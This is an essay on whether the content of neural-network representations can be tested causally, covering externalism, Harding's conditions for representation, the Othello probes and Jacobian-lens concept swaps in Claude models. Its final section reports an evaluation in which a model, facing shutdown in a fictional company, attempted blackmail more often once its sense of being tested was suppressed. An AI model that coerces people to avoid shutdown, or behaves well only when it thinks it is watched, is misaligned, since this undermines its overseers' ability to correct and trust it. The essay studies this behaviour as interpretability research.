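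Externalists hold that content often depends on a system's surroundings in this way. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that people on a planet just like Earth, but with a chemically different liquid in its rivers, would refer to that liquid when they said "water", however similar their brains were to ours. Other theories hold that content also depends on history. Dretske held that a state represents what evolution or learning has given it the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan also based content on function and history, but in her theory a state's content depends on what has to be true for the parts of the system that use the state to do their job in the normal way. On either view, a network with randomly generated weights that happened to match those of a trained network would represent nothing, even though the two networks would give identical answers.

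Harding writes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that content supervenes on the vehicle that bears it. That is reasonable when the task and the source of the inputs stay fixed, as they do in her setting, but both differ between the laboratory and the factory.

This problem differs from exclusion, which arises because nobody can change a feature while holding its neurons fixed. If a feature's content depends on the world, an experimenter can change the content while holding the neurons fixed. She disconnects the toys, connects the valves, and supplies the same four numbers. The content changes, but all thirteen variables and the answer stay the same, so the content fails the test for being a cause. Woodward's amended definition of an intervention still requires the activations to be held fixed, because it exempts only variables related by supervenience or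 definition, and this kind of content isn't related to the activations in either way.

On ordinary runs, the toys affect the answer because their shapes determine X3 and X4. But a patch of (0,0) can make the network answer as if the shapes matched when they don't, so a real match between the toys can't account for the effect of every state with that content.

### Ways in which content could still explain an output

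Dretske answered by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a room cools and the heating comes on, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever connected the thermostat to the boiler, such as an electrician's work, and it explains why a fall in temperature turns on the heating rather than the lights. Dretske held that content matters as a structuring cause. If gradient descent had trained the small network, it would have given H3 and H4 their outgoing weights because their values indicated whether the second pair matched, and using those values reduced errors. What the values indicated would help to explain why (1,0) leads to "no" when the first pair matches, but not why (1,0) occurs on a particular run.

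Patching provides no evidence for this claim because it doesn't change the weights. An experimenter would have to study training instead, for example by retraining the network on examples where the second pair doesn't affect the right answer and checking whether the same connections form.

Critics reply that past correlations, not the content of the present state, shaped the weights. Language models add a practical difficulty because, as Harding notes, developers train them in stages with different objectives, and it is unclear whether learning from examples within a prompt counts as a process that fixes what a state is for. A model may therefore use a state in a task for which no training process selected that state.

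In 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended a more modest role for higher-level properties, which they called program explanation. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular molecule breaks the first bond in the glass. The temperature still explains the crack, because it ensured that some molecule would break a bond. Similarly, "different" ensures that H3 and H4 are in one of two patterns, both of which produce the same answer.

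Jackson and Pettit distinguish a property that ensures an effect from one that produces it. Content can ensure an effect if we hold the surroundings and the history fixed, because whenever the laboratory copy represents a difference in shape, it is in one of those two patterns. The meaning of the soprano's words, by contrast, does not ensure that anything breaks, because she could have sung the same words too softly. Jackson and Pettit's account therefore defends content as part of an explanation without making it a cause in the sense that Kim wanted.

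An internal state may also get its content from its place in a working system, including what causes it and what it causes. Geiger and colleagues describe this view as common. If so, patching gives direct evidence about one part of the content, the state's effects, but none about its normal causes, because a patch overrides them. The view also faces the difficulty Rellihan raised about pain, because content defined by its effects is not fully distinct from them.

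Anyone who holds this view has two options for the toys and the valves. The two copies have identical roles inside the network, so either they share a thin content, such as "the last two inputs match", or their roles extend beyond the network to the objects. Harding describes both options, which philosophers of language developed for human thought. The network's workings do fix the thin content, and patching is relevant to it, but that content is not about toys or valves.

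Many current theories combine these ingredients. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, for example, holds that representations are internal states that correlate with or correspond to something in the world and take part in processes that serve a task. On his view, natural selection and learning explain why such arrangements arise. No single experiment can therefore test for content.

### Harding's three conditions

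Harding turns this tradition into tests for language models. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

The information condition requires only observation. The experimenter trains a probe for the property and checks its predictions on new inputs. A successful probe guarantees some mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property:

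```
information = uncertainty about the property
              − uncertainty that remains once the activations are known
```

If all sixteen inputs of the small network are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the second pair matches. Knowing both H3 and H4 removes all of it. Knowing only H3 removes about 0.31 bits, because we can tell whether the pair matches when H3 is 1 but not when it is 0. The figures are the same in the damaged copy, where H4 has no effect on later neurons.

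Testing the use condition therefore requires an intervention. Harding's test reduces the information that the activations carry about the property, leaves other information alone, and checks whether performance worsens in the expected way. A simple version for the small network overwrites H3 and H4 with their values from a randomly chosen input. They then carry no information about the current pair, and the share of correct answers falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Overwriting H4 alone in the damaged copy does not affect accuracy, so the information in H4 is present but unused.

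The output has to change in the expected way because a fall in performance alone doesn't show which feature the intervention changed. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing information about whether the subject is singular or plural should move both towards 50 per cent. If the model instead gave "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its performance might fall just as far, but the experimenter would have changed the tense and left the information about number intact.

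The experimenter tests for misrepresentation by correcting the state and checking whether the output improves. In Harding's example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activity so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

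Not every wrong answer involves misrepresentation. The small network wrongly answers "no" on (1,0,200,0), but its first hidden layer correctly registers that both pairs are different, and the error arises later. Suppose instead that a faulty sensor reports (1,1,1,0) when all four toys are balls. H3 and H4 are then (1,0), and the network answers "no". Whether (1,0) is a misrepresentation depends on what it is about, because it is false of the toys but true of the numbers X3 and X4. Patching H3 and H4 to (0,0) would correct the answer, but we need the task or the training history to say that the state was supposed to track the toys.

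Philosophers disagree about this last condition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that on Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if that thing has a probability of 1, given the state and certain background conditions. A state can't carry false information in that sense, so a theory that allows misrepresentation needs something besides information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the condition out. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular task, so accuracy and inaccuracy explain nothing by themselves.

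### Testing a rival label

Several descriptions may satisfy all these conditions. When the inputs are 0 or 1, "X3 and X4 are different" is true exactly when "X3 + X4 is odd" is, so the two labels fit the same neurons and predict the same result for every patch. To tell them apart, we need an input on which they disagree, such as (1,1,2,0), where the last two numbers are different but their sum is even. On this input, H3 is 2, Y is 0.02 and the answer is "no", which favours "different".

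Someone could object that this input is outside the range for which we designed the network. That matters if content depends on training history, because if two properties always occurred together in training, the network may not have acquired the function of tracking one rather than the other. Harding accepts that when an experimenter can't control for one property while intervening on another, it may be indeterminate which of them the activity represents.

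The board game Othello provided an early case in which researchers had a real choice of how to label the features. In 2022 Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without showing it the board. They could read the contents of each square from the model's activity. When they altered the activity to encode a different piece on a square, the model's predicted moves generally changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. This also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model was not just recalling familiar positions.

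Li and co-authors labelled the squares black, white or empty. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a simpler, linear description worked if they labelled each piece "mine" or "yours", according to whether it belonged to the player about to move. The two sets of labels are interchangeable on a single turn but not across turns, because a black piece is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Comparing turns therefore favoured the new labels over "black" and "white". The comparison couldn't show that the activity was about a wooden board, since lists of moves from a different game with the same structure would have produced the same model.

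### Swapping a spider for an ant

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim a causal role for a wide range of named concepts, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the activity of each layer. On average over a thousand texts, adding activity along this direction makes the model more likely to produce that word at the current position or a later one. They call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the set of states made up of a few such directions the J-space.

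To exchange two concepts, researchers measure how much of each concept's direction the activity contains and swap the two amounts. If the amounts were 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 5, and everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. The size of the change therefore depends on how strongly the concepts were present. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. After a swap of "spider" for "ant", it answers 6. Across 50 prompts that, like this one, involve an unstated step, the model's top answer changed to the one that fits the new concept 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

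Several other labels would fit the direction for "ant". It might be just a tendency to say the word "ant", since the method uses that tendency to find the direction, but the model said "6" rather than "ant". In another experiment, the same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. When a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of "small", swapping the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". A concept that several later computations can use would explain all these results, while a tendency to say an English word would explain none of them.

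The "spider" direction might instead contain some of the answer "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping concepts and answers over different ranges of layers. If the concept swap worked only because the direction contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which supports the view that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

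An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears on whether any large change related to a concept would work. They recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about each concept, which gave them a second representation of the concept, and split this into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, then tried to replace its choice with another, using changes of equal size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials with the J-space part and 5 per cent with the remainder. With the original word directions, it did so in 88 per cent.

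In a similar comparison on 90 reasoning prompts, the J-space part produced the new answer 61 per cent of the time and the remainder 28 per cent. When Gurnee and colleagues also prevented the remainder from altering the concept's J-space activity in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent. The remainder is a better control than a random direction because it comes from the same concept. They used random directions as a control when they removed activity from the J-space. In Harding's terms, most of the activity associated with a concept may bear information about it that the model hardly uses for these tasks.

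The outputs that the intervention didn't change are the most useful for choosing a feature's label. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but unstated, and swapped the model's representation of that language for that of another while it read the question. When the passage was in Spanish and the swap was to French, the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Answers like these changed on essentially every trial. Yet when asked to continue the passage, the model wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the passage.

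If the direction represented "this text is in Spanish" for every purpose, we would expect the continuation to change too. The results favour a narrower description, such as "the language to use in answering questions about this text is Spanish". But the swap altered only the activity at the question, so the model could still have picked up the language directly from the passage. An experiment on line lengths avoided that problem by swapping at every position. Replacing a count in the forties with one in the sixties changed the model's answer about a line's length, but not where it broke the next line. However, the method had found no numbers in the activity while the model was continuing the text, so there was little to swap. Together the experiments make the narrower label plausible but don't quite establish it.

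The labels also fit some concepts better than others. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another, and succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They had the most success with countries and the least with number words. They suggest either that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or that the directions for number words don't match its working representation of numbers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add that the 25 or so concepts active at once are often redundant, and may be facets of one object or scene. "Spider" could then be the nearest single word for something broader.

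An outside commentary, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, concludes that the method is finding something significant, but warns against reading too much into interpretations made after seeing the results. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, reports that the lens identified the model's answers less well than a simpler method in all eleven layers tested. The replication averaged over only 30 texts, and later 150, and it tested how well one can read concepts with the lens rather than what happens when one swaps them. This is a reason not to assume the labels apply to small models, but it doesn't contradict the results of the swaps in Claude.

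### "This is a test"

A label is harder to check when it describes a model's assessment of its own situation. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before the model replied, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and fragments, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", across the middle layers and at every position. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

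The model stated that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of being evaluated is one cause of the model's good behaviour. They add that it can't be the only cause, because the model still refused to blackmail anyone in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

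The fall from 71 to 3 per cent is weaker evidence for the label than it looks, because the method selects directions by their tendency to make the model say such words. The change in blackmail is more informative, because nobody selected the directions for their effect on it. But instead of "this is a test", the directions might represent that the story is invented, that its details are implausible, or that the model should be suspicious, and any of these could also discourage blackmail.

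An experimenter could distinguish some of these labels by varying the scenario. A realistic case that the prompt calls a test should activate "this is a test" but not "this is invented", while a request to continue a short story should do the opposite. The experimenter could then remove the "fictional" and "testing" directions separately and see which removal affects the decision in each case. Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength would show how much of the change comes from simply disturbing the model.

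Sutter and colleagues' experiment on addition suggests also checking for effects that the label can't explain. The Jacobian lens is harder to fit to a false label, because it calculates its directions from general text and not from the behaviour under test. Even so, if removing the directions for "fake" and "fictional" made the model equally likely to abandon unrelated rules in plainly real situations, "this is a test" would be the wrong label for what those directions contribute.
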